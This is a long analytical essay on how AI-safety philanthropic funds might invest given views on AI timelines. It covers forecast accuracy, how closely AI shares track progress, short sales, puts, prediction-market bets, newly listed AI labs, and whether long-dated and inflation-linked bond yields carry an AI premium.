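Superforecasters and subject experts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 of them, and it later scored their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both underestimated AI progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

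A later panel may be repeating the error. The median expert surveyed by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI arrived in November 2026, about a year after the survey. Spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, that 60% would imply roughly a 4% chance of success within the first year. One early success can't show that a forecast was badly wrong, but together with the 2022 results it suggests that a fund can reasonably hold faster timelines than the experts do.

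Having shorter timelines than the experts doesn't necessarily mean having shorter timelines than the market, though. Over three years, the value of AI-linked companies rose by $27 trillion, equal to 36% of the value of the whole US stock market, according to an article quoted in NextDraft's *The Ante Establishment*. Investors probably underrated AI at the start of that period, and people who bought early because of their timelines did well. But this was one large bet on one industry, and even a fairly priced bet sometimes pays off well, so luck may explain some of their gains.

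This reason to trade now depends on whether prices are still too low, and the evidence is mixed. According to the article in NextDraft, it would take extreme optimism to expect the profits needed to justify the rise. By December 2025 most investors and business leaders, including many who were enthusiastic about AI, agreed that there was an AI bubble, according to Fortune (2025). Prices have mostly risen since. According to *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026), the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index peaked on 6 October 2026 and had fallen 8% by the start of November. A fall of that size is well within the ordinary range for such shares, so it doesn't show which side is right.

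Some price movements look hard to reconcile with efficient markets. In February 2026 a blog post by Citrini Research imagined AI pushing unemployment above 10% by 2028, and software shares fell, as The Irish Times reported in *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). The post was a thought experiment with no new data. Prices that overreact to a story can be wrong in either direction, so this is a reason to trust prices less, but it doesn't suggest that AI shares are cheap.

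Large technology companies' spending may not be a better guide to AI timelines than share prices. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have been investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a signal that they expect transformative AI, but warns that each may be spending because it fears a competitor will get there first, or because it has few other attractive uses for its cash.

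An investor can also forecast a technology correctly and be wrong about who profits from it. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) gives the example of broadcast television, which transformed family life but was free to viewers and barely showed up in economic statistics. Lamont, in *AI and the stock market*, sees unusually large potential gains and losses in shares but does not think they are in a bubble. In Lamont's worst case, today's listed companies resemble Blockbuster in 1999, the video rental chain that lost out to Netflix, where an investor who was entirely right about home video could still have lost everything.

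A fund has reason to give its own timeline more weight when it plans grants than when it trades. For grants, the timeline only has to be right about AI, while a profitable trade also requires it to differ from what other investors already expect and to be connected to the profits of the companies the fund owns.

The table shows how much this matters to the two funds described earlier. Each fund averages its own probability of fast progress with the market's 20%, and γ is 1.

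| Weight on the fund's own forecast | AI holding, short-timelines fund (own probability 50%, R = 1/3) | AI holding, long-timelines fund (own probability 10%, R = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 75% | −1% | 25% |
| 50% | −12% | 37% |
| 25% | −22% | 47% |
| 0 | −31% | 57% |

The more the funds defer to the market, the more their portfolios differ, because deference removes the disagreement about timelines but leaves the disagreement about R. A fund can therefore doubt its ability to beat the market and still hold a very unusual portfolio.

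The short-timelines fund loses the equivalent of about 10% of its money if it trusts its own forecast completely and the market's odds turn out to be right, and about 13% if it defers completely to the market and its own forecast was right. It should own AI shares only if its own forecast deserves more than about three-quarters of the weight. The forecasting record from 2022 to 2026 gives some support to fast timelines, but little support for trusting a forecast that much over the market's.

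## How closely AI shares follow AI progress, and how to bet against them

A fund can be right about R and still gain little from a tilt if the shares it avoids don't follow the speed of AI progress. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a safety dollar does one unit of good if progress is fast and two if it is slow. A dollar in cash then does 1.5 units on average. A fairly priced position costs $1 and pays $2 if AI shares fall, which happens half the time. If the shares fall only when progress is slow, the position does 2 units of good on average, a third more than cash. With a correlation of 0.3, the most Dickens expected from a simple basket of AI shares, only 65% of the falls happen when progress is slow, and the position does 1.65 units, 10% more than cash.

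### What Dickens measured in 2022

In 2022 the AI industry was too young to test directly whether its shares follow AI progress. Only one fund specialising in AI shares was more than four years old, so *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* used substitutes. One test compared revenue growth with share returns across 66 industries from 1973 to 2013. The average correlation, weighted by industry size, was 0.21. But any industry's revenue and returns partly follow the whole market, and subtracting the market from both figures reduced the correlation to 0.04.

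Dickens also compared semiconductor shares with three measures of AI progress. Two of them converted the size of large AI models into expected performance.

| Measure of AI progress | Period | Correlation with semiconductor shares | With the S&P 500 | With semiconductors minus the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI tests | 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Computing power used in training | 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
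| Number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) | 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The S&P 500 did about as well as semiconductor shares in two of the three tests, and Dickens concluded that there was no reason to use semiconductors as a hedge. The last column is more encouraging for a fund that plans to short AI shares and buy others, but all these figures come from 10 to 14 yearly observations. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.17 from 14 observations is compatible with a true value between −0.4 and 0.6. Dickens also found that the S&P 500's correlation with AI progress turned negative if the data started in 2012 instead of 2008.

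Dickens's range of 4% to 20% for the yearly volatility of AI progress is just as imprecise. The low figures came from Metaculus forecasts and the high ones from industry revenues. An appendix estimate based on parameter counts was 9% or 51%, depending on how strongly performance improves with size. With volatility at 15% and the other inputs from the earlier example, a correlation of 0.17 reduces the best tilt from 12% of the fund to 7%, and a correlation of 0.04 reduces it to less than 2%.

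Test scores may also be a poor measure of how close AI is to human-level ability. The writer Gwern raised this objection, but Dickens thought it did not rule out a useful hedge, since share prices could follow real progress more closely than they follow test scores.

### Evidence from 2023 to 2026

Newer studies use daily and weekly prices, which provide many more observations. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski built an index of AI usage from January 2024 to April 2026, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. For each week, they measured how closely every US company's shares had followed the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for overall market movements.

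They then looked at 29 model releases by five leading developers. Over the five trading days after a release, the fifth of companies whose shares had followed AI usage most closely beat the fifth whose shares had followed it least by 1.7%. When they adjusted for other known influences on returns, the gap fell to 0.9% and was only weakly significant.

Share prices therefore do respond to AI news, but not always at the companies an investor would expect. Retailers had the most positive average exposure of any industry, while the average for high technology was close to zero. Western Digital, which makes data storage, and NRG Energy, a power company, were among the large companies with the most positive exposure. AMD, which designs AI chips, was among the most negative, so a fund that shorted AMD to bet on slow AI might have bet in the wrong direction.

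Usage is an imperfect measure of progress. It can jump because prices fall, even if the best models have not improved. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI usage, and much of that share comes from software developers. Thirteen weeks of returns give a noisy estimate for any single company.

The same study suggests that betting against AI was expensive. From March 2024 to March 2026, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 0.6% a week. A fund that shorted the first group and bought the second would have lost about 27% a year at that rate, before fees. Some of the gap may be a lasting reward for bearing AI risk, which an investor betting on slow AI would have to keep paying. Some may reflect unexpected good news, which need not recur. When Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with major releases, the gap fell to 0.34% a week.

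The type of release may matter too. Björkegren found signs that AI-linked US technology shares did worse around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, though the data were too noisy for much confidence. This would make sense if free models advance the technology but reduce what companies can charge for it.

### Why AI shares can fall while AI advances

The clearest case is the fall in chip shares in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, at less than a twentieth of the price of o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 17% between 24 and 27 January and an index of chip shares lost 9%. Investors feared that if developers could build good models so cheaply, they would need fewer chips. The shares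 fell because one part of AI progress, the reduction in cost, was faster than investors expected, so a bet against Nvidia would have paid off even though progress was not slow.

Demand for chips kept growing afterwards. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Models also improved. Evaluators had judged R1 mostly on exam questions, but by July 2026 they were grading new models on long business projects that required finished spreadsheets and presentations.

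Chip shares fell again in July 2026, for several reasons. At the start of the month the chip index lost 12% in two sessions while the Dow Jones index of large US companies reached a record (Constantin, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, 2026). Investors were moving money from chips into software. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026) pointed to high valuations and doubts about how long the AI spending boom would last. On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. By the next day the chip index was 20% below its recent high (鉅亨網, *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘*, 2026).

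The selling continued on 28 July, when the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung each fell by more than 13%. The Chinese report *半导体股抛售加剧 AI内存芯片巨头重挫超5%* (中财网, 2026) mentioned doubts about the return on AI investment and fear of higher US interest rates. Alphabet's shares had dropped the week before because the company planned to spend more on AI, even though extra spending should, if anything, speed up AI progress.

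None of these explanations involves AI improving more slowly. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it and went to the top of the ranking kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A fund that shorted chip shares at the start of July would have made a good profit that month, even though AI progress was still fast. If R is below 1, the fund's money does less good when progress is fast.

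Kimi K3 also shows how progress at one company can hurt another. Between 15 and 17 July, shares of Zhipu and MiniMax, two rival Chinese AI laboratories, fell by 35% and 17%, while Nvidia fell by less than 5%. Taboga warns that earnings reports and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran also affected prices over the same days, so nobody can say how much of each fall Kimi K3 caused.

Competition can keep profits low for years while usage grows. In January 2025, the proprietary models of the four leading US laboratories handled 64% of the text passing through OpenRouter. By July 2026 their share had fallen to 23%, while total text on the platform had grown almost fortyfold. OpenRouter customers can switch models unusually easily, so these figures exaggerate the change in the wider market. But if other customers follow, AI could spread rapidly while its makers earn much less than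 they need to justify their share prices.

Overbuilding could even lower share prices while speeding up AI progress. If companies build more data centres than customers will pay for, their shares will fall, but researchers could then rent the computers cheaply, as long as the owners keep them running.

Interest rates affect AI share prices because investors expect much of the profit from AI to arrive far in the future. If they raise the return they require from 8% to 10% a year, the present value of a profit due in 20 years falls by 31%. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022 as central banks raised rates, although OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year.

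The effect of regulation depends on its form. A limit on training large models would reduce both progress and profits, so a bet against AI shares would pay off when progress slows, as intended. Strict liability for harm to customers might cut profits but leave research largely unaffected, so the bet could pay off without a slowdown.

AI share prices can also stay high when progress slows. If new models stop improving much, AI companies could cut their spending on training and earn more from the models they already have. A fund that bet against their shares to profit from a slowdown would then lose money.

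### Owning less AI

The simplest way to own less AI than the index is to buy an equal-weighted fund, which puts the same amount into each company in the S&P 500. It would have about 8% of its money in the 41 AI-related companies that Bianco counted, compared with 49% for the index. The fund charges slightly higher fees because the manager must keep rebalancing, and it holds more of the smaller companies than the index does. The main cost is the gain investors miss if AI shares rise.

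A fund that excludes the "technology" sector may still own Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, because index providers put them in other sectors. A manager who wants to avoid AI therefore has to choose companies individually, and utilities and equipment makers that depend on data centres are hard to classify.

All these portfolios do badly if an AI slump causes a general recession. Recent falls in AI shares have spread fairly little to the rest of the market. The S&P 500 lost only 1.5% in the days when Nvidia lost 17%, and the Dow set a record in July 2026 while chip shares were falling. A longer slump that stopped data centre construction could hurt other companies more.

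Some shares might gain if AI disappoints, because investors have marked them down for fear that AI will take the companies' business. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices around AI news in early 2026 and found the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue AI agents most directly threatened. If the threat fades, those shares could recover, and a fund could own them without borrowing or paying a premium. The study is small and exploratory, though, and AI could disappoint its investors but still be good enough to take these companies' customers.

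### Short sales

Besides the borrowing fee, a fund that shorts AI shares pays the lender any dividends and has to leave cash with a broker as security. Its profit can't exceed the price it sold the shares for, but its loss has no limit.

The first half of 2026 shows the danger of shorting chip shares. At its peak, the chip index had doubled since the start of the year. A fund that shorted $10 million of the index in January would have been down about $10 million, and its broker would have demanded more cash as the index rose. After the index fell 20% in July, the fund would still have been down about $6 million. A fund could limit its losses by reducing the position as prices rise, but it would then gain less from the eventual fall.

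Buying an equal value of other shares protects the fund from a rise in the whole market, which makes the trade a purer bet on AI. But the fund then has two sets of shares that can move for unrelated reasons, and a takeover or a good earnings report could hurt it even if AI progress is slow.

### Put options

A put limits the buyer's loss to what the put cost. Suppose a fund of AI shares trades at $100, and a one-year put that allows the owner to sell at $70 costs $4, which is about what the standard formula gives if investors expect 46% volatility and interest rates are 4%. A safety fund with $100 million spends $1 million on 250,000 puts. If the AI fund trades at $40 when they expire, each put pays $30, so the safety fund receives $7.5 million and profits by $6.5 million. It breaks even if the AI fund trades at $66, and loses the full $1 million if the AI fund trades above $70.

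The table compares the positions for a $100 million fund over one year if other shares don't change in price. It excludes interest, dividends and fees.

| Portfolio, final value in $ million | AI shares fall 60% | AI shares fall 25% | AI shares unchanged | AI shares double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund, 49% AI | 70.6 | 87.8 | 100 | 149 |
| Equal-weighted fund, 8% AI | 95.2 | 98 | 100 | 108 |
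| No AI shares | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No AI shares, $10 million short in AI | 106 | 102.5 | 100 | 90 |
| No AI shares, $1 million of puts | 106.5 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Moving from the index fund to no AI shares adds $29 million in the worst fall, while the puts add only $6.5 million. A fund that still owns an ordinary index fund should usually sell some of its AI shares before buying puts.

The fund has to buy new puts every year. At $1 million a year, the puts lose money in the long run unless AI shares fall by 60% within a single year at least once every seven and a half years. The fund can accept some financial loss for the sake of its mission. If every payout came in a slow-progress world where a dollar did a third more good than average, one such fall every ten years would be enough to justify buying the puts.

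Puts also work badly against a gradual decline. If AI shares lose 20% a year for four years, they end up 59% lower, but the fund in the example spends $4 million on puts and receives nothing, because each new put starts from the latest price. This is a serious weakness, since slow progress might disappoint investors gradually instead of causing a crash. Puts that last several years handle a gradual decline better, but cost more at the start.

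A donor who has to keep AI shares for now could pay for puts by selling calls, which give someone else the right to buy the shares at a set higher price. The donor gives up gains above that price in exchange for protection against a large fall. This is a good trade for a donor with R below 1, because the gains given up come mostly when progress is fast.

### Bets and prediction contracts

Bets on AI milestones don't depend on how closely share prices follow AI progress. On a prediction market, a fund could buy a contract that pays $1 if AI has not automated AI research by the end of 2030. Suppose the contract costs 70 cents. Someone who expects AI to reach the milestone by then puts in the other 30 cents, and the exchange holds the full dollar. That bettor gets the dollar if AI reaches the milestone in time; otherwise the fund gets it in early 2031.

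The delay makes the contract more expensive than it looks. At 4% interest, 70 cents in government bonds would grow to 82 cents over four years. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds, a fund that cares only about profit should buy the contract only if it thinks the chance of winning is above 82%. A safety fund that puts the chance at 70% could still buy it for the mission, but only if R is below about 0.5, ignoring fees and diminishing returns.

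In a private bet, the two sides can choose when each pays. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 has little use for winnings after that, so the fund could pay first. It might hand over $1 million now and receive $1.5 million in January 2031 if the transformation has not happened. This suits both sides, but the fund then depends on the other person's ability to pay. People who expect fast progress often own AI shares, so if the transformation hasn't happened and they owe the fund $1.5 million, they may also have lost much of their money. Holding the money in escrow, with a neutral third party, would remove this risk, but then the other side couldn't spend it early.

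AI might meet the exact terms of a prediction market while remaining far from transformative, or transform the economy without ever meeting them. A market on a distant milestone may also have too few traders to take a bet of several million dollars.

An investment bank could in principle sell a larger contract linked to a measure of AI progress. Dickens considered such an "AI progress swap" for hedgers and expected it to cost too much, because banks charge heavily for unusual products and even a perfect correlation can't make up for a poor return. A fund that wants money in slow worlds could instead trade directly with one that wants money in fast worlds. But if both would spend the money on AI safety, the trade doesn't change the field's total in either world. The field gains only if the other side would have spent the money on something else.

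### What the listing of AI laboratories changes

Until recently, most investors could bet on AI laboratories only through companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which own stakes in them but earn most of their money from other business. Zhipu and MiniMax now trade on the stock market, and Anthropic has done so since November 2026. These companies depend much more directly on AI, so their shares may follow its progress more closely than the shares Dickens studied. Anthropic has traded for only a few weeks, which is far too short a time to tell.

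Investors can now also bet directly against a laboratory. This may be expensive at first, because few shares are available to borrow while employees and early investors cannot sell. Those holders often cannot hedge either, since the agreements that stop them selling after a listing usually also forbid short sales and puts. Once the restrictions end, a donor who holds shares can diversify by selling them, without finding a private buyer.

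A single laboratory's share price still depends heavily on how the laboratory compares with its rivals, as Zhipu's fall in July 2026 suggests. Over the same days, contracts tracking the expected share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not yet listed, fell by only 1.8% and 5%, though these contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges with few participants. A basket of laboratories and their suppliers is therefore a better bet on the speed of AI progress than any one of them.

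After a laboratory lists its shares, an index may add it, and funds that follow the index then have to buy the shares. A safety fund that holds an ordinary index fund could therefore increase its AI exposure without deciding to.

### Effects on the companies and conflicts of interest

Selling AI shares probably does little to slow AI. One reason, which Halstead explains in *Is impact investing impactful*, is that in large public markets, investors who care only about profit will buy when a boycott pushes the price below what they think the company is worth. Dickens mentioned an unpublished calculation in which Harris found that divesting had a positive but negligible effect, although an analysis by Christiano was more favourable to divestment. Another reason is that most purchases of listed shares pay a previous owner rather than the company. Buying newly issued shares, in a private funding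 round or a stock market listing, does give the company money it can spend on research.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious concern. A safety organisation that owns AI shares becomes richer when AI companies do well, which could make it slower to support costly regulation or a pause. Keeping the shares in a foundation prevents personal profit, but the staff may still want the foundation to have more to give away.

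A fund that shorts AI shares has a conflict of interest if it also pays for a campaign to restrict AI. It could profit if the campaign succeeds and prices fall, and opponents could present its warnings as an attempt to push prices down. Some safety researchers also test models before release, and trading on what they learn could be illegal. The fund could reduce these risks by publishing its positions, giving an outside manager fixed rules, and keeping that manager away from grantees' confidential work. Owning fewer AI shares than the index does creates a much weaker conflict, because the fund receives no payment when an AI company fails.

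## Long-dated bonds and real interest rates as bets on slow progress

Bets on shares depend on which companies profit from AI, but government bond prices depend more broadly on how much people want to save. In theory, that changes whenever people expect AI to transform their lives, for better or worse. If faster progress raises interest rates, long-dated bonds lose value when progress is fast and keep or gain value when it is slow, so a safety fund could bet on slow progress by holding them, without shorting anything.

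### Why fast progress should raise interest rates

People who expect AI to make them much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, because an extra dollar will mean little to them by then. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they may not live to spend the money. Both groups lend less and try to borrow more, which raises the real interest rate until enough people are willing to lend.

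The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule. Suppose a saver lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r and gets back 1 + r dollars. Next year's dollars are worth less to the saver for three reasons. People are impatient, they may not survive the year, and if their spending has grown by g, an extra dollar is worth only (1 + g)^(−γ) times as much to them. They keep lending until the interest makes up for all three, which is roughly when

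real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth

Here γ is the public's rather than the fund's, but it means the same thing. The table assumes impatience of 1% a year.

| | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, no extinction risk | 3% | 11% |
| γ = 1, extinction risk of 1% a year | 4% | 12% |
| γ = 2, no extinction risk | 5% | 21% |
| γ = 2, extinction risk of 1% a year | 6% | 22% |

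The prospect of abundance and the prospect of extinction push real interest rates in the same direction. This gives bets on real rates an advantage over AI shares, which could rise sharply if fast AI progress goes well but become worthless if it goes badly.

### How rates move the price of a long bond

Payments on an inflation-linked bond (called TIPS in the US) rise in line with consumer prices, so the bond's yield is a real interest rate. The simplest bond to analyse is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end. If a 20-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bond will pay $100 in today's money, its price in dollars at a yield of y is 100/(1 + y)^20.

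| Real yield | Price | Change from a yield of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $82.0 | +22% |
| 2% | $67.3 | |
| 3% | $55.4 | −18% |
| 5% | $37.7 | −44% |
| 7% | $25.8 | −62% |

The bond has a duration of about 20. A two-year bond would lose less than 6% if its yield rose from 2% to 5%, so only long bonds are a strong bet on interest rates.

How much a long bond can gain depends on how much AI has already raised its yield. Suppose growth is 2% a year for the next ten years, then either stays at 2% if progress is slow or jumps to 10% for another ten years if it is fast. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the 20-year yield should be 3% if investors are sure of slow progress and 7% if they are sure of fast. If they give fast progress a 20% chance, the bond's price is the weighted average of its prices in the two worlds, or $49.5 per $100 of face value, which corresponds to a yield of 3.6%.

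The extra 0.6 percentage points is the AI premium. If investors learn that progress will be slow, the premium disappears and the bond gains 12%, whereas it loses 48% if they learn that progress will be fast. Weighted by the probabilities investors assign to each outcome, the gain and loss cancel, as they should at a fair price. The gain is small because investors already mostly expect slow progress.

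### What low yields seemed to say about timelines

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the Ramsey rule in their forum post *AGI and the EMH* to work out what bond investors believed about AI. With γ at 1, growth of 30% a year would imply a real interest rate of 31%. The 30-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6% and averaged only 0.7% over the year, and in autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. The three concluded that investors saw little chance of transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, whether it went well or badly, and firmly rejected timelines of under ten years.

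This inference needs evidence that real yields rise with expected growth, and earlier studies often found a weak link or none. Most estimated real yields by subtracting an inflation forecast, based on past inflation, from the yields of ordinary bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, took real yields directly from inflation-linked bonds. In data from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real yields preceded faster growth over the next 10 years, and the US and UK data showed the same over 15 and 20 years. The paper also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. After an adjustment for default risk, real yields were higher where forecasters expected more growth.

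The periods overlap, though, and growth in the four countries moves together, so the charts contain far fewer independent observations than they appear to. None of the four has grown at anything like 10% a year for decades. The data support the direction of the Ramsey rule at ordinary growth rates, but an investor has to rely on theory for the growth rates AI might bring.

Chow and colleagues advised people who expected AI sooner than investors did to borrow cheaply for the long term, or to bet that real yields would rise. Holding long bonds is the opposite bet. Their advice has paid off so far, since the 30-year real yield has risen from 1.6% to 3.3%, though this doesn't prove that AI caused the rise. A rise of that size cuts the price of a 20-year zero-coupon bond by about 28%.

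### Why faster growth might leave rates low

Uncertainty about growth lowers real interest rates, while higher expected growth raises them. People who don't know how rich they will be save more as a precaution, and if growth is lognormal, this lowers the rate in the Ramsey rule by half of γ² times the variance of growth. At γ = 2, a standard deviation of 2% lowers the rate by only 0.08 percentage points. A standard deviation of 10% lowers it by 2 points, enough to cancel one percentage point of extra expected growth. That would not offset a jump to 10% growth, but it could determine whether yields rise or fall when AI news changes expectations only slightly.

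The gains from AI may also go to a small group. If most people expect to lose their wages, they will want to save more, even if the economy is booming. Chow and colleagues replied that bond prices reflect investors' wishes roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on prices. They also argued that 30% growth could not happen without benefits across the whole economy.

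Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which the objection holds. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The people who profit from AI hold risky assets, and the people who set the price of safe bonds don't share the profits. In that model, long bonds would not lose value if AI progressed quickly, so they would be useless as a bet on slow progress. In an earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives pushes interest rates up instead.

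Growth might also leave people wanting to consume more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however much they already consume, so they still have a reason to save. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions, but point out that a risk of extinction would still raise rates.

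Critics of that claim argue that savings are useful only in the futures a person survives, so someone who fears extinction might plan for those futures and save as much as before. The best evidence against this comes from how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. By contrast, fear of a disaster that most people would survive increases saving, because people save to get through it. Public alarm about AI could therefore push yields up or down, depending on whether people expect to survive the disaster they fear.

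Investment also links AI to interest rates, regardless of how consumers save. Cowen predicted that an AI boom would raise real rates for a long time because companies would need a lot of capital and could earn high returns on it. This link is the most useful one for a bet on slow AI progress because companies can stop borrowing for data centres within a year or two if AI disappoints, whereas the public's expectations about growth decades ahead may change slowly.

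### What yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) ran the most direct test so far in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which they extended in July 2026. They compared US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learn from such releases that AI is advancing quickly, the Ramsey rule suggests long-term yields should rise. On average they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

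Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the dates by how a Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive changed. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that looked like news of faster progress. To check that this wasn't chance, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a result this strong less than 1% of the time when measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and 4% of the time with 30 days on either side.

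A stricter test, which does not assume that labs choose their release dates independently, gave 3% and 12%. The results also had the same direction whichever three releases Andrews and Farboodi left out, and in each of three separate periods. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that yields dipped around these releases, but weaker evidence that the dip lasted.

An effect this large is hard to believe if it was permanent. Thirty releases that each lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points would have lowered them by 3 points in total. Since the 30-year real yield rose by 1.7 points between the end of 2022 and December 2026, other forces would have had to push it up by almost 5 points. In a simple version of the Ramsey model with γ at 2, each release would have lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction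 or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi call these estimates surprisingly large and look for other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that the gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save more of their income and buy more bonds.

Björkegren found that yields rose around open-weight releases, which brings the combined effect of all releases close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the AGI forecast closer and those that pushed it back. This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, though Björkegren's sample ended earlier and covered different models. Both yield movements were smaller in inflation-linked bonds than in ordinary ones.

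If yields fall on news of faster progress, long bonds are a bet on fast AI. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in the yield would raise the price of a 20-year zero-coupon bond by about 2%, so a fund that bought the bond to bet on slow progress would get the opposite of the payoffs it wanted. But the studies only cover the weeks around each release. The Ramsey rule makes its strongest prediction about a world in which rapid growth or serious danger has become obvious, and no one has yet seen how bonds behave in such a world.

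### Whether bondholders are betting on AI already

Government bonds also carry the risk that the government can't pay its debts without inflation or default. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, April 2026) argues that AI could reduce this risk, using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official US budget forecasts. Under those rules, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over a decade, federal revenue would be $572 billion lower but mandatory spending only $43 billion lower. Faster growth would have the reverse effect, leaving more money to pay bondholders.

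They calculated that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If investors took this fully into account, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by about 0.7 points. The calculation already allows for real interest rates to rise with growth, as the Ramsey rule implies. By the same reasoning, disappointing growth would raise yields. If yields rose by 0.7 points, a 20-year ordinary zero-coupon bond would lose about 12% of its value in the slow-progress world, where a fund with R below 1 most wants money.

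Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default around the releases, which counts against the fiscal explanation. It doesn't rule that explanation out, since a government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation reduce the real value of its debts instead of defaulting. PIMCO, a large bond manager, attributes about half of the fall in yields around releases to a smaller term premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding long bonds instead of a series of short ones. A smaller term premium fits both the fiscal explanation and a greater demand for safe assets. PIMCO also expects AI to benefit bonds over the medium term, a conclusion that suits its business because it sells bond funds.

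A fund worried about the US budget could buy British or German inflation-linked bonds as well, since those governments depend less on taxes from American AI companies. The drawback is that their yields probably contain a smaller AI premium. One portfolio manager quoted in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) said defence, energy security and infrastructure were driving European yields more than AI was.

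### How much of today's yields is an AI premium

On 3 December 2026, the 10-year US real yield was 2.93% and the 30-year was 3.31%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Ordinary bonds of the same maturities yielded 5.07% and 5.42%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish fitted a line to their data that predicted US growth of 2.6% a year from the 10-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, though they warned that this took the data far too seriously. At the December 2026 yield, the same line predicts growth of about 4% a year. That is well short of explosive growth but implausibly high as a general forecast, so expected growth is probably not the only reason real yields rose.

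AI companies' borrowing is another reason. Robertson reported that by mid-August, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. At that pace they would borrow about $350 billion over the year, compared with a US budget deficit of $1.9 trillion. Investors also pointed to solid economic growth, the prospect of higher central bank rates, and the end of central bank bond buying.

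Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations rather than debt, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They ranked inflation and budget deficits ahead of AI.

The economist Robin Brooks attributes much less of the rise in yields to AI. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, compared saving and investment across the US economy and concluded that the budget deficit was overwhelmingly to blame. Companies were drawing on other people's savings far less than they had in the technology boom of the early 2000s. Brooks also suggested that officials in Washington like the AI explanation because it distracts from the deficit.

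If AI has raised yields, a fall in AI shares should lower them, and three episodes in late 2026 give a rough test.

- On 15 October, an AI scare coincided with a fall of 0.09 points in the 10-year yield and 0.10 points in the 30-year yield, even though two inflation reports that day were higher than expected, according to Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. A 30-year ordinary bond would have gained about 1.5%.
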